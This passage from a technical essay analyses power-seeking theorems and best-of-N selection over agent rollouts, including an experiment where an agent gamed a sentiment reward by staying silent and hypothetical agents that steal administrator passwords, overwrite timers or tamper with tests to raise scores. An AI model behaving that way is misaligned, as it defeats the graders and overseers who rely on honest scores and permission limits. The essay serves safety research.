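$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The term $v\xi$ is a number that the program needs for its search: the value $v$ that the new behaviour must exceed, times the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself. Until $E$ happens, $\nu$ and $\nu'$ make the same predictions, so no amount of data can lower the weight of one relative to the other. Applying this to every candidate model shows that, once $E$ happens, the imitator gives near-optimal pursuit of $U$ a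 weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.

A policy can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then pursue $U$ for the rest of its life, while its total KL divergence from the imitation policy stays bounded by a multiple of $\Delta$. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy continues or on how the demonstrators would have behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

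The theorem is less alarming for a chooser that ranks whole rollouts than for reinforcement learning. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the switch would require a KL divergence of about 69 nats, which a loose KL limit in reinforcement learning might allow. But a best-of-N chooser would need around $2^{100}$ rollouts for the switch to have a good chance of appearing among them. Turn-level selection falls between the two. With eight candidates per turn, the worst-case amplification factor grows eightfold each turn, so it would pass $2^{100}$ after 34 turns.

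Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder form of the effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral, an open-weight model, played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. It used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the transcript showed a pattern of it. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the unmodified base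 model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept silent like this. If they are right, the agent was exploiting a behaviour that the base policy produced more often than the people it learned from did.

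The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple to describe. The result was also bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. Both budgets are well above the 3.6 nats that best-of-100 selection can supply, but turn-level selection with eight candidates could exceed 10 nats by its ninth turn.

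### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator also keeps a weighted set of candidate models, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the most plausible models assigns, rather than averaging the models' predictions. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

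Suppose two models of an engineer remain plausible. One predicts a 90% chance of an ordinary rewrite of the query and a 10% chance of a backup. The other predicts an 80% chance of a rewrite, a 10% chance of a backup and a 10% chance of copying a password. An imitator that averaged them equally would copy the password 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator rewrites the query 80% of the time, makes a backup 10% of the time, never copies the password on its own and asks for help the other 10% of the time.

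If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how many models count as plausible, and a low enough value keeps the true model in the set with high probability. Any rollout that the imitator completes without help is then at most as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so the best-of-N cap for these rollouts can use the demonstrator's rate of power-seeking. If that rate is zero, the cap is also zero.

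The drawback is that somebody has to be available to answer the imitator's requests for help. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, but the requests never stop. In a toy example by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and starts with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

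Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models. The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base policy. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

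Pessimism also makes it harder to find rare successes, which is the purpose of sampling many rollouts. On a hard task where only one in 100,000 samples is a safe rollout that passes, plausible models of the demonstrator may well assign different probabilities to the steps that lead to it. The pessimistic imitator would then be as likely to ask for help at those steps as before copying a password.

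## Where the assumptions about environment structure fail

The caps on best-of-N depend on how often the policy produces each kind of rollout. The counts of objectives also depend on how the chooser's scores divide rollouts into outcomes. In Turner and Tadepalli's framework, an outcome can be a state, a whole trajectory or receiving a physical item. The proof holds for all of these, but the same action can lead to many outcomes under one definition and only one under another.

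### Stop or continue

Suppose an agent first chooses "stop" or "continue" and then makes two button presses, each either left or right. After "continue", each of the four possible sequences of presses leads to a different result. After "stop", the agent still presses the buttons, but the result is always the same.

If a maximizer scores only the final result, "stop" leads to one result and "continue" leads to four. Exchanging the score of the "stop" result with each of the other four gives four suitable swaps, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 4:1 for "continue". With five different scores, the ratio is exactly 4:1, because 24 of the 120 ways to assign them give "stop" the top score and the other 96 give it to one of the "continue" results.

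If the maximizer scores the full transcript, including the buttons pressed, it chooses among eight transcripts, four of which begin with "stop". "Stop, left, right" can score 10 while "stop, right, right" scores 0, although both end the same way. Exchanging the scores of the four "stop" transcripts with those of the four "continue" transcripts turns every objective that favours one action into an objective that favours the other. Equal numbers of objectives therefore favour each action, so there is no tendency towards either.

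If "stop" ends the run, the agent presses no more buttons, so only one transcript begins with "stop". The 4:1 ratio then returns, even though the scores still cover actions. The tendency disappears only if the record keeps branching after the agent loses its influence.

The same difference appears in best-of-N. Suppose an imitation policy makes all three choices by tossing a coin, and we average over all permutations of the scores. If the chooser scores transcripts, it picks a "stop" rollout 50% of the time at every batch size. If it scores results instead, with the same policy and environment, repeated "stop" rollouts count only once, and the figure falls to about 27% for a batch of ten and approaches 20% as the batch grows.

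### Scoring histories, observations or states

Turner analyses a larger version of this problem. An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect what it observes. Turner compares this move with flipping the second pixel, after which the agent's actions still affect what it observes.

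If the objective scores the complete sequence of images, then in an image with only four pixels, death leads to one sequence and survival to $4^{49}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$, so at most about one permutation in $3 \times 10^{29}$ favours death. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, survival leads to $10^{196}$ sequences. In the larger image, even a partial loss of control can remove almost all of these sequences. A first move that left only two pixels responsive would allow about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ sequences, and the set available with full control contains more than $10^{181}$ copies of that smaller set.

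If the objective also scores the agent's choice of pixel at every step, the two first moves lead to the same number of histories, and the tendency disappears. Turner expects optimal behaviour under a typical objective of this kind to look like random twitching.

Reward functions on states fall in between. Turner considers an agent that maximizes average reward and stays in its final image forever, so only that image matters. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a surviving agent, one for each pattern of four pixels. The correct number is eight, because 50 single flips always leave an even number of pixels changed, which makes half the patterns unreachable. Either number gives a far weaker tendency than the number of complete image sequences does.

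| What gets its own score | Outcomes after the fatal move | Outcomes after the other move | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations at every step | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | none |
| Observations at every step | 1 | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | strong |
| Final image | 1 | 8 | moderate |

Turner infers that convergent incentives come from caring about the consequences of actions rather than from having preferences as such. The result for action histories follows from the theorems in deterministic environments. For random environments, Turner only expects that nothing interesting will appear.

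"None" in the table refers to the count over permutations. A rule for scoring transcripts could still strongly reward either survival or death.

### What a grader reads

The word "state" can make it hard to tell which row of the table applies to a language-model agent. Bhandari and colleagues use it to mean the agent's whole history, so two different sequences of commands never lead to the same state, even if they leave the machine in the same condition. A reward function that gives each such state its own score is therefore scoring transcripts, so the first row applies, not the last.

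The same agent can fall in a different row if the grader changes. Bhandari and colleagues describe a common setup in which the only reward comes at the end, when a verifier checks whether the final state is correct. If the verifier inspects only the machine, the last row applies. The language-model judge that Kwok and colleagues use reads whole rollouts, so the agent stays in the first row.

Hiding the agent's commands from the grader may not change which row applies. A terminal usually prints each command back on the screen, so the observations already contain the actions. Turner notes that copying each action into the next observation makes histories of observations alone equivalent to histories that also include actions.

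An agent at a terminal can also face the equivalent of buttons that do nothing. Suppose it breaks its own shell, so that every later command returns the same error. It has lost control of the machine, but each new command it types still creates a different transcript. Breaking the shell is therefore no worse than keeping it intact when objectives assign arbitrary scores to transcripts, but most objectives favour keeping it intact when the arbitrary scores apply to the machine's final state.

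Submitting an answer is different because it ends the run. If an agent has five turns and can either submit or run one of ten commands at each, 11,111 possible transcripts end in a submission and 100,000 end because the turns run out. A maximizer with arbitrary scores on transcripts would therefore favour never submitting by about 9:1. Best-of-N sampling from an imitation policy that normally submits its work wouldn't produce this tendency, because base-rate neutrality would keep the average submission rate near the policy's own.

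The grader's input also determines whether an option-preserving act counts as a separate outcome. If an agent reads an administrator's password and leaves no trace on the machine, a verifier that checks only the machine's final state must give this rollout the same score as one in which the agent never read it. Saving a copy of the password changes the final state, so the verifier could score that rollout differently. A judge that reads the transcript can detect both acts, but the permutation count gives no reason to expect it to favour either.

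### The dispute over what counts as a state

The commenter Ofer objected that the result depends on how the state is represented. In Ofer's example, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, each sequence of actions leads to a different state, and the possible futures form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. POWER, averaged over independent random rewards, is then equal in every state. Including the blog removes the tendency to keep options open, even though the blog affects nothing else in the world.

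The objection also applies in the other direction. One could describe a dead end as a million states that look alike to us, and most reward functions would then favour the dead end.

Turner once accepted this argument but later rejected it. Turner now argues that the task's dynamics and the agent's design together fix the model, because the design determines how the agent represents observations and actions. Saying that Pac-Man's death is really 5 googolplex different states is therefore a claim about the agent's design, and for the ordinary game it is false. Turner accepts that if rewards could distinguish that many ways of dying, optimal policies would tend to die.

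Another commenter replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Turner answered that the design is an empirical matter. We may not know how future agents will represent the world, but we still can't pick whichever representation gives the answer we want.

Ofer also gave a version of the objection that doesn't involve a blog. In a deterministic world with reversible dynamics, the present state usually reveals everything the agent has done, so a complete description of the world already contains an action log. Ofer found it absurd that this tiny part of the state could eliminate instrumental convergence.

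Turner agreed with the calculation and accepted its conclusion for arbitrary objectives over states that include the log. Objectives that ignore the log keep the tendencies they had without it, but they are a special class. Turner also called the log strange because, unlike an ordinary security camera, it keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has blown the agent up.

Ofer and Turner disagreed partly about what "instrumental convergence" means. Ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, possibly including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. A capable chatbot rewarded for results might manipulate the customer and seize resources to secure its reward. Turner replied that this shows an incentive under one particular reward function, whereas instrumental convergence requires an incentive under most of them. Ofer wanted to weight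 goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with more weight on simple goals. Turner doubted that simplicity would settle the question, since many simple goals concern the action log itself.

Turner's reply gives a clear answer for a fixed system. But when a chooser ranks rollouts, the relevant representation is the chooser's, which designers can change quickly. Replacing a verifier that inspects the machine with a judge that reads transcripts can remove a 4:1 tendency without changing what the policy can do. This supports a weaker form of Ofer's objection, that the count reflects the scoring system as much as the agent's power over the world.

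Thorstad turns the same sensitivity into a dilemma by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then designers can easily deal with agents that avoid shutdown by offering them Dreamland. They can instead say that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument, because shutdown counted as a small set only through the same way of counting states.

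In the stop/continue example, we could build a small Dreamland by letting the agent end its run with any of 20 farewell messages. "Stop" then wins by 5:1 if each message gets its own arbitrary score, but "continue" still wins by 4:1 if the grader ignores the messages. Turner's remark about Pac-Man's many deaths amounts to accepting the first result, and it is consistent. But few designers would write a separate score for each farewell, so adding the messages would probably change the count without changing the agent's behaviour. The count is informative only if the objectives people might use distinguish between the outcomes it includes.

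### Gambles that no swap can match

Even with the outcomes fixed, an action can lead to more options without being favoured by most objectives. Turner gives a counterexample with three outcomes. Set A contains one option, $(1, 0, 0)$, which produces the first outcome for certain. Set B contains two gambles, $(0, 0.3, 0.7)$ and $(0, 0.7, 0.3)$. Relabelling the outcomes cannot turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A.

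For the SQL agent, the outcomes could be that the slow query stays as it is, that a fast query replaces it, or that the database ends up corrupted. A then means leaving the query alone, and B contains two risky rewrites. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer compares the following expected utilities:

| Slow query | Fast query | Corrupted database | Value of A | Best value in B | Better set |
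|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 6.3 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 6.3 | A |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.7 | B |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9.7 | B |

A wins under four of the six permutations, although B has twice as many options. If the middle utility is 5 instead of 9, B wins under four. "Most" must hold in every orbit, so neither A nor B wins for "most" utility functions here. B still has a slight advantage on average, containing the best option about 57% of the time if the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

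Which option selection favours can depend on whether it happens before or after the rollouts run. A chooser that ranks plans or single actions in advance has to compare gambles, as the maximizer in the table does, while one that ranks finished rollouts can see how each gamble turned out. Suppose the policy proposes the three options equally often. Each of the three outcomes then appears in exactly a third of finished rollouts, because B's two gambles balance each other. Best-of-N on finished rollouts therefore has the uniform draws that the theorem requires. For any batch of two or more, it favours B, a rewrite, under four of the six permutations, whereas ranking the same options in advance with the same utilities favours leaving the query alone.

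### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real environments rarely have the exact symmetries that the proofs require. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the similarity required by their theorem on long-run behaviour, and they leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work.

Differences in timing can also break the symmetry. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" describes the symmetries needed for its results at every discount rate as hard to satisfy, because the swap must preserve when the agent visits each state, not only where it ends up. The results for average reward need only the long-run destinations to match, which is common in regular environments. For example, if a robot can reach three similar rooms, swapping the room numbers turns its long-run behaviour in one room into the same behaviour in another.

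A per-turn penalty can eliminate the 4:1 majority for "continue". Suppose the five results score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the grader deducts a point per turn, and "stop" reaches its result after one turn and "continue" after three. "Stop" then has a two-point advantage, so it wins when its result scores 4 or 3, ties at 2 and loses at 1 or 0.

Turner argues that exact symmetry shouldn't be necessary, because adding some irregular randomness to an environment would hardly make agents lose their tendency to stay alive. In this view, the exact result is an especially strong case of a broader pattern. The argument appeals to common sense and isn't a theorem, but we can test it on the stop/continue example.

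Suppose each plan after "continue" produces its intended result 97% of the time and each of the other three results 1% of the time, while "stop" remains certain. Then "stop" can no longer be exactly swapped with any of those plans. If the five scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, "stop" is the best choice 21.2% of the time, compared with 20% under exact symmetry. On average, then, Turner is right that a little irregularity makes little difference.

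The guarantee for every orbit is much more fragile. Suppose the scores are 100, 99.9, 99.8, 99.7 and 0. Unless the result of "stop" scores 0, every plan after "continue" carries a 1% risk of scoring 0, and the possible gain is too small to justify that risk. "Stop" therefore wins in four fifths of this orbit, which reverses the original ratio. Such objectives are plausible, since a designer may consider most results about equally acceptable and one of them a disaster.

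Chess offers some evidence from an environment without exact symmetry. In experiments with programs that gave positions random scores, those that searched more deeply consistently beat those that searched less deeply. The deeper programs tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later, because a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain the most extreme score. Beal and Smith, who studied the effect, point out that having many moves available goes together with having a winning one. Like the 21.2% calculation, the experiments show a tendency under random scores, not a majority in every orbit.

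Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a series of choosers converges to one that satisfies the "most" inequality, then under rather mild conditions the choosers in the series will also satisfy it from some finite point on. This could apply to value iteration, a standard algorithm that gradually improves its estimates of how valuable each state is. If the conjecture holds, value iteration that runs for long enough will tend to produce power-seeking policies before it reaches an optimal one.

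For best-of-N, the conjecture holds if there are finitely many outcomes, the policy can produce each of them, and no two have the same score. The number of possible rankings is then finite, and under each ranking the chance of picking the top outcome approaches 1 as N grows. In the earlier SQL example, for instance, the 2:1 ratio returns at 69 draws.

The noisy version of "continue" shows why the conjecture needs its conditions. For any fixed set of five different scores, the maximizer's choice settles on the noiseless choice as the noise shrinks towards zero. But at every noise level above zero, some scores are close enough together to reverse the ratio, so no such level works for all objectives.

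Rare random events matter less to a chooser that ranks finished rollouts. If an accident happens in one rollout in a million, a batch of ten has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing one. In every other batch, the chooser picks the same rollout as it would if the accident were impossible. Turner similarly argues that an event the agent almost never encounters during training should have no practical effect on what it learns.

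### Infinite and partly hidden environments

The counting theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply it to partly observed environments with infinitely many states. One obstacle is that the theorem compares the sizes of sets, and "twice as many" has no clear meaning if infinitely many objectives in an orbit favour A and infinitely many favour B. Turner considers the finite case adequate in practice, since a finite mind can only consider finitely many outcomes. The number of possible rollouts is also finite, because an agent with a limited context can only produce finitely many transcripts.

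Partial observation is a more serious problem for agents at a terminal. In an informal account of the theorems, Turner explains that they apply to a partly observed world if the objective scores observation histories, and to a fully observed world if it scores states. They did not yet apply to a partly observed world when the objective scores states, which is the situation of an agent that sees only command output but is graded by a verifier that inspects the whole machine.

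Hidden facts are a problem because they turn certain results into gambles. Suppose that after "continue", the first press selects a pair of results, and a switch the agent can't see determines which of the two each second press produces. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, every plan that continues gives an even chance of each result in one pair. With independent random scores, "stop" is then best about 38% of the time, up from 20% without the switch. An agent that plans in advance has much less reason to continue, although all four results are still possible.

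Turner lists uncertainty about the environment itself as another gap in the theorems. It can have the same effect as a hidden switch, because an agent that doesn't know which of two machines it is using faces the same kind of gamble. A chooser that ranks finished rollouts avoids the gamble because each rollout already has a definite result. If the five results were equally common among the rollouts, best-of-N would again favour "continue" by at least 4:1. But the policy still has to propose rollouts without seeing the switch, and how often it continues depends on what its demonstrators did when they couldn't see it either.

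## From most objectives to one scoring rule

A deployed chooser uses only one scoring rule, such as a set of unit tests, a rubric or a learned reward model. The theorem describes how choices vary across that rule's orbit. The fact that most permutations favour B therefore predicts the chooser's behaviour only if we have a reason to treat its rule as typical of the orbit.

### How typical the rule has to be

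Suppose we haven't seen the rule yet, and let $\mu(\theta)$ be the probability that the designers end up with rule $\theta$. Turner and colleagues argue that if the environment has the right symmetries, someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. This amounts to giving every rule in the orbit the same $\mu$, so the probability of getting a rule that favours B is the fraction of those rules that do.

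The probabilities don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose each rule that favours A has $n$ swapped versions, as in the theorem, and each version is at least $c$ times as probable as the original. The swapped versions all favour B and never coincide, so adding up their probabilities gives

$$P(\text{rule favours } B) \ge nc\,P(\text{rule favours } A).$$

In the stop/continue example, $n$ is 4. If the designers are at most four times as likely to write a given "stop" rule as to write each of its swapped versions, their rule is at least as likely to favour "continue" as "stop". If they are 1,000 times as likely, the inequality allows odds of up to 250 to 1 for "stop". Even a very large $n$ gives no useful bound if designers would almost never write the swapped rules.

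### A test suite and its orbit

Suppose the designers of the SQL task write three tests. The new query must return the same rows as the old one, it must run faster, and the database must be unchanged. Suppose also that the agent can leave the machine in 1,000 final states, and that ten of them pass all three tests.

A permutation can give the ten passes to any ten states, so the orbit contains about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ rules. About 90% of them fail all ten correct states. A designer who wrote one of these would notice as soon as a correct query failed, so $\mu$ is practically zero for most of the orbit.

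Designers' mistakes often produce rules outside the orbit. If they forget to test whether the database is unchanged, the rule might pass 15 states instead of ten, in which case it can't be a permutation of the intended rule. The five extra states are also far from random, because each still contains a fast query that returns the right rows. Whether the mistake helps option-preserving rollouts depends on what else those states contain, such as a new administrator account that the agent created for itself.

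The count is more realistic if we permute only the weights in a rule, as Turner and Tadepalli do with the items in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a rubric assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four criteria: correct rows, speed, testing on live data and staying within the agent's permissions. One rollout meets only the criteria for correct rows and permissions. Another uses an administrator's password and meets every criterion except permissions. Of the 24 ways to assign the points, 18 give the rollout with the password a higher score, two give it a lower score and four produce a tie. If the password helped only with speed, each rollout would score higher under 12 of the 24.

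People could plausibly write any of these 24 rubrics, so the count is better evidence here than it was for the test suite. But designers who worry about stolen passwords would probably give permissions the most points. If permissions get 4 points, six rubrics remain. Each rollout wins under two of them and the rollouts tie under the other two, so the password rollout no longer has a majority.

### What designers don't know about their rule

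Defenders of the counting argument can reply that designers often don't know which outcomes their rule will favour. Turner and colleagues suggest that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid encouraging harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad, a critic of the power-seeking argument, describes two well-known examples of such surprises. In one, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to turn the red brick on its end and let it fall. In the other, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head.

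Simplifying a rule doesn't reliably prevent this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper shows that leaving out some terms, or ignoring small differences between similar outcomes, usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy.

Designers are often wrong about their rules, but typicality also requires their errors to be spread fairly evenly over the orbit. The errors in the Lego and tomato cases don't look evenly spread. Both systems found easy ways to satisfy a measurement, and neither gained any lasting options by doing so. Such shortcuts favour option-preserving rollouts only when they require extra access, as they would if an agent needed an administrator's password to edit the tests.

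Typicality is most plausible for a learned reward model, because nobody set its scores individually and its scores for unfamiliar rollouts may be close to arbitrary. But if those scores are arbitrary over whole transcripts that never repeat, base-rate neutrality applies, so the chooser picks option-preserving rollouts about as often as the policy produces them. In that case, even a perfectly typical rule creates no general tendency towards power.

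Once a scoring rule exists, designers can also run it on examples of both kinds of rollout. The results are much better evidence than a count over rules they didn't write. The count is mainly useful for rules nobody has written yet and rollouts nobody has thought to test.

### From useful to pursued

Even if power helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments for instrumental convergence tend to run together:

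- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

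Thorstad's example is money, which would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who do pursue money have no interest in ruling the world.

The gap between the first two claims is smaller for a chooser that ranks rollouts. Thorstad has other values that count against robbery, but a test suite that checks only rows and speed doesn't lower a rollout's score for stealing a password. If that rollout scores highest, the chooser picks it. Any safeguard has to come from the policy, which may rarely propose such a rollout, or from a scoring rule that penalises the theft.

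The theorem still doesn't help show that pursuing power would lead to catastrophe. It compares sets of outcomes without measuring how much harm they involve, so a set can count as larger because it includes one copied password or because it includes control of a whole company's network. Thorstad also objects that, in Turner and colleagues' sense, seeking power only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals. An agent could do that to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

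Thorstad objects to typicality with another example about crime. Suppose you can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 permutations of your values, 18 rank a crime highest. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it wouldn't make you more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, a machine with more possible final states has more ways to go wrong, but this alone doesn't make its designers more likely to write a test that rewards one of those failures.

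Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to avoid such values because it could learn morality reasonably well, even from imperfect training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and takes its refusal as evidence that language models already understand the point. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task, where the harmful step may be much less obvious. The argument also doesn't apply to unit tests, which have no understanding of morality. It is more relevant to a language-model judge that reads the transcript, because the judge could recognise a theft that the rubric didn't list.

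### What random objectives predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks how much follows from it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every possible world has the same expected value for Sia, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much Sia values one world is independent of how much Sia values the others. For any two acts in a single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. But some acts are still more likely than others to be the best of three or more, and sequences of decisions produce further biases.

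One bias favours acts that leave less to chance, which Gallow proves for normally distributed desires. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages are less extreme than single values. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to rank either best or worst. The hidden switch in the stop/continue example helped "stop" for the same reason. A chooser that ranks finished rollouts avoids this bias too.

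In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping its current desires, because a future self with different desires might make choices that Sia now dislikes.

The third bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, is the closest to Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose Sia can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. Nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so if Sia can commit to a plan, it waits on the first day with 90% probability. Unlike a chooser that ranks rollouts, Sia doesn't need a policy to propose those plans first.

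This bias can favour risking death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. The bias also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people, since a world with other agents may present Sia with more decisions. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

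Tarsney defends a form of convergence using weaker assumptions than Gallow's. Besides the symmetry between permutations, Tarsney assumes only that no range of utility functions has zero probability and that agents are almost never indifferent between all outcomes. A situation gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. There are several ways to make "wider" precise, and they support predictions of different strengths:

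- If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first.
- If the first situation's range extends beyond the second's in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes chooses the first.

The result about every direction is unusual because it holds for each objective separately. An agent with one known scoring rule would choose the more powerful situation no matter how atypical its rule was. But Tarsney acknowledges that real options rarely compare this clearly, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

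Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11.

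Scoring rules also differ in how many results they accept. A strict test suite passes very few, while a safety filter might reject only a few disasters. Designers usually know which kind of rule they have written, even if they can't predict every result it will favour. They can therefore work out the count for rules of that kind without a measure of power that applies to all rules.

According to Tarsney, convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power tempting, unless pursuing it required great sacrifices or they already expected a very good result. Convergence may have little predictive value in a world where even the strongest agents have many rivals and seeking power is risky. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance of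 power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be alarming, but doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents are random.

An agent with administrator access to a sandbox can create almost any final state for a verifier to inspect, and perhaps change the tests. An agent that planned to maximize its score would therefore want this access under almost any scoring rule. An imitation policy doesn't plan around the score, so its rollouts with administrator access won't necessarily score higher than its other rollouts.

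The chooser favours these rollouts only to the extent that they score higher. Designers can estimate the effect from the base rate and the pass rates with and without administrator access, and they don't need to assume anything about permutations.

### Reward in training and scores in selection

Turner (2022) gives a different reason for caution when inferring an agent's behaviour from its reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that led it to recognise rubbish and put it away. The robot doesn't have to care about the reward, or even represent it. Turner has since criticised the first power-seeking paper for treating reward as the trained agent's goal, and thinks his paper with Tadepalli does this less.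 Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward affects how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

This caution doesn't apply when a chooser selects a rollout, because the score determines which one is selected. A commenter on Turner's follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, mentions an AI that was supposed to minimize a function's running time but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Suppose one of the SQL agent's rollouts does this and the chooser ranks rollouts by measured time. The chooser selects that rollout whether the policy was trying to get a high score or had merely imitated a programmer who once cheated on a benchmark. If the designers replace the timer with one the agent can't reach, the rollout immediately loses its advantage.

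The caution applies again if developers train the policy on the winners. Suppose 1% of rollouts overwrite the timer and always win. With best-of-10, they make up about 9.6% of the winners, and a policy that imitated the winners exactly would overwrite the timer in about 9.6% of its runs, even without a chooser. Fixing the timer after training removes the advantage in selection but doesn't change what the policy has learned. Turner and Tadepalli similarly attribute retargetability in reinforcement learning to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces.

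The policy could also learn different things from the same winning rollouts. It might learn to overwrite timers, to make tests pass by any means, or to seek high scores for their own sake. In his follow-up post, Turner argues that the cheating seen in recent language models is nearly always an unintended way of completing a task, not an attempt to control the reward. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

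One commenter on the post thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 weakly want to "solve the task", in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, and that further training could strengthen this. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from such training.

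Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue internal goals, and that different reward functions would produce different goals. If so, they expect advanced reinforcement learning to produce power-seeking policies under most settings of the reward function. To apply this to a policy trained on the rollouts one chooser selected, we would have to assume that the chooser's scoring rule is typical of its orbit and that permuting the rule would change the learned goals correspondingly.

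## Experiments on best-of-N selection in agents

In theory, a larger N can make a rare kind of rollout up to N times as common or remove it almost entirely, depending on where the scoring rule ranks those rollouts. Finding out which happens in practice requires an experiment with an actual policy and scoring rule. Most such experiments test whether the selected behaviour is correct or safe, and hardly any test whether it keeps options open.

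### A robot arm with a faulty verifier

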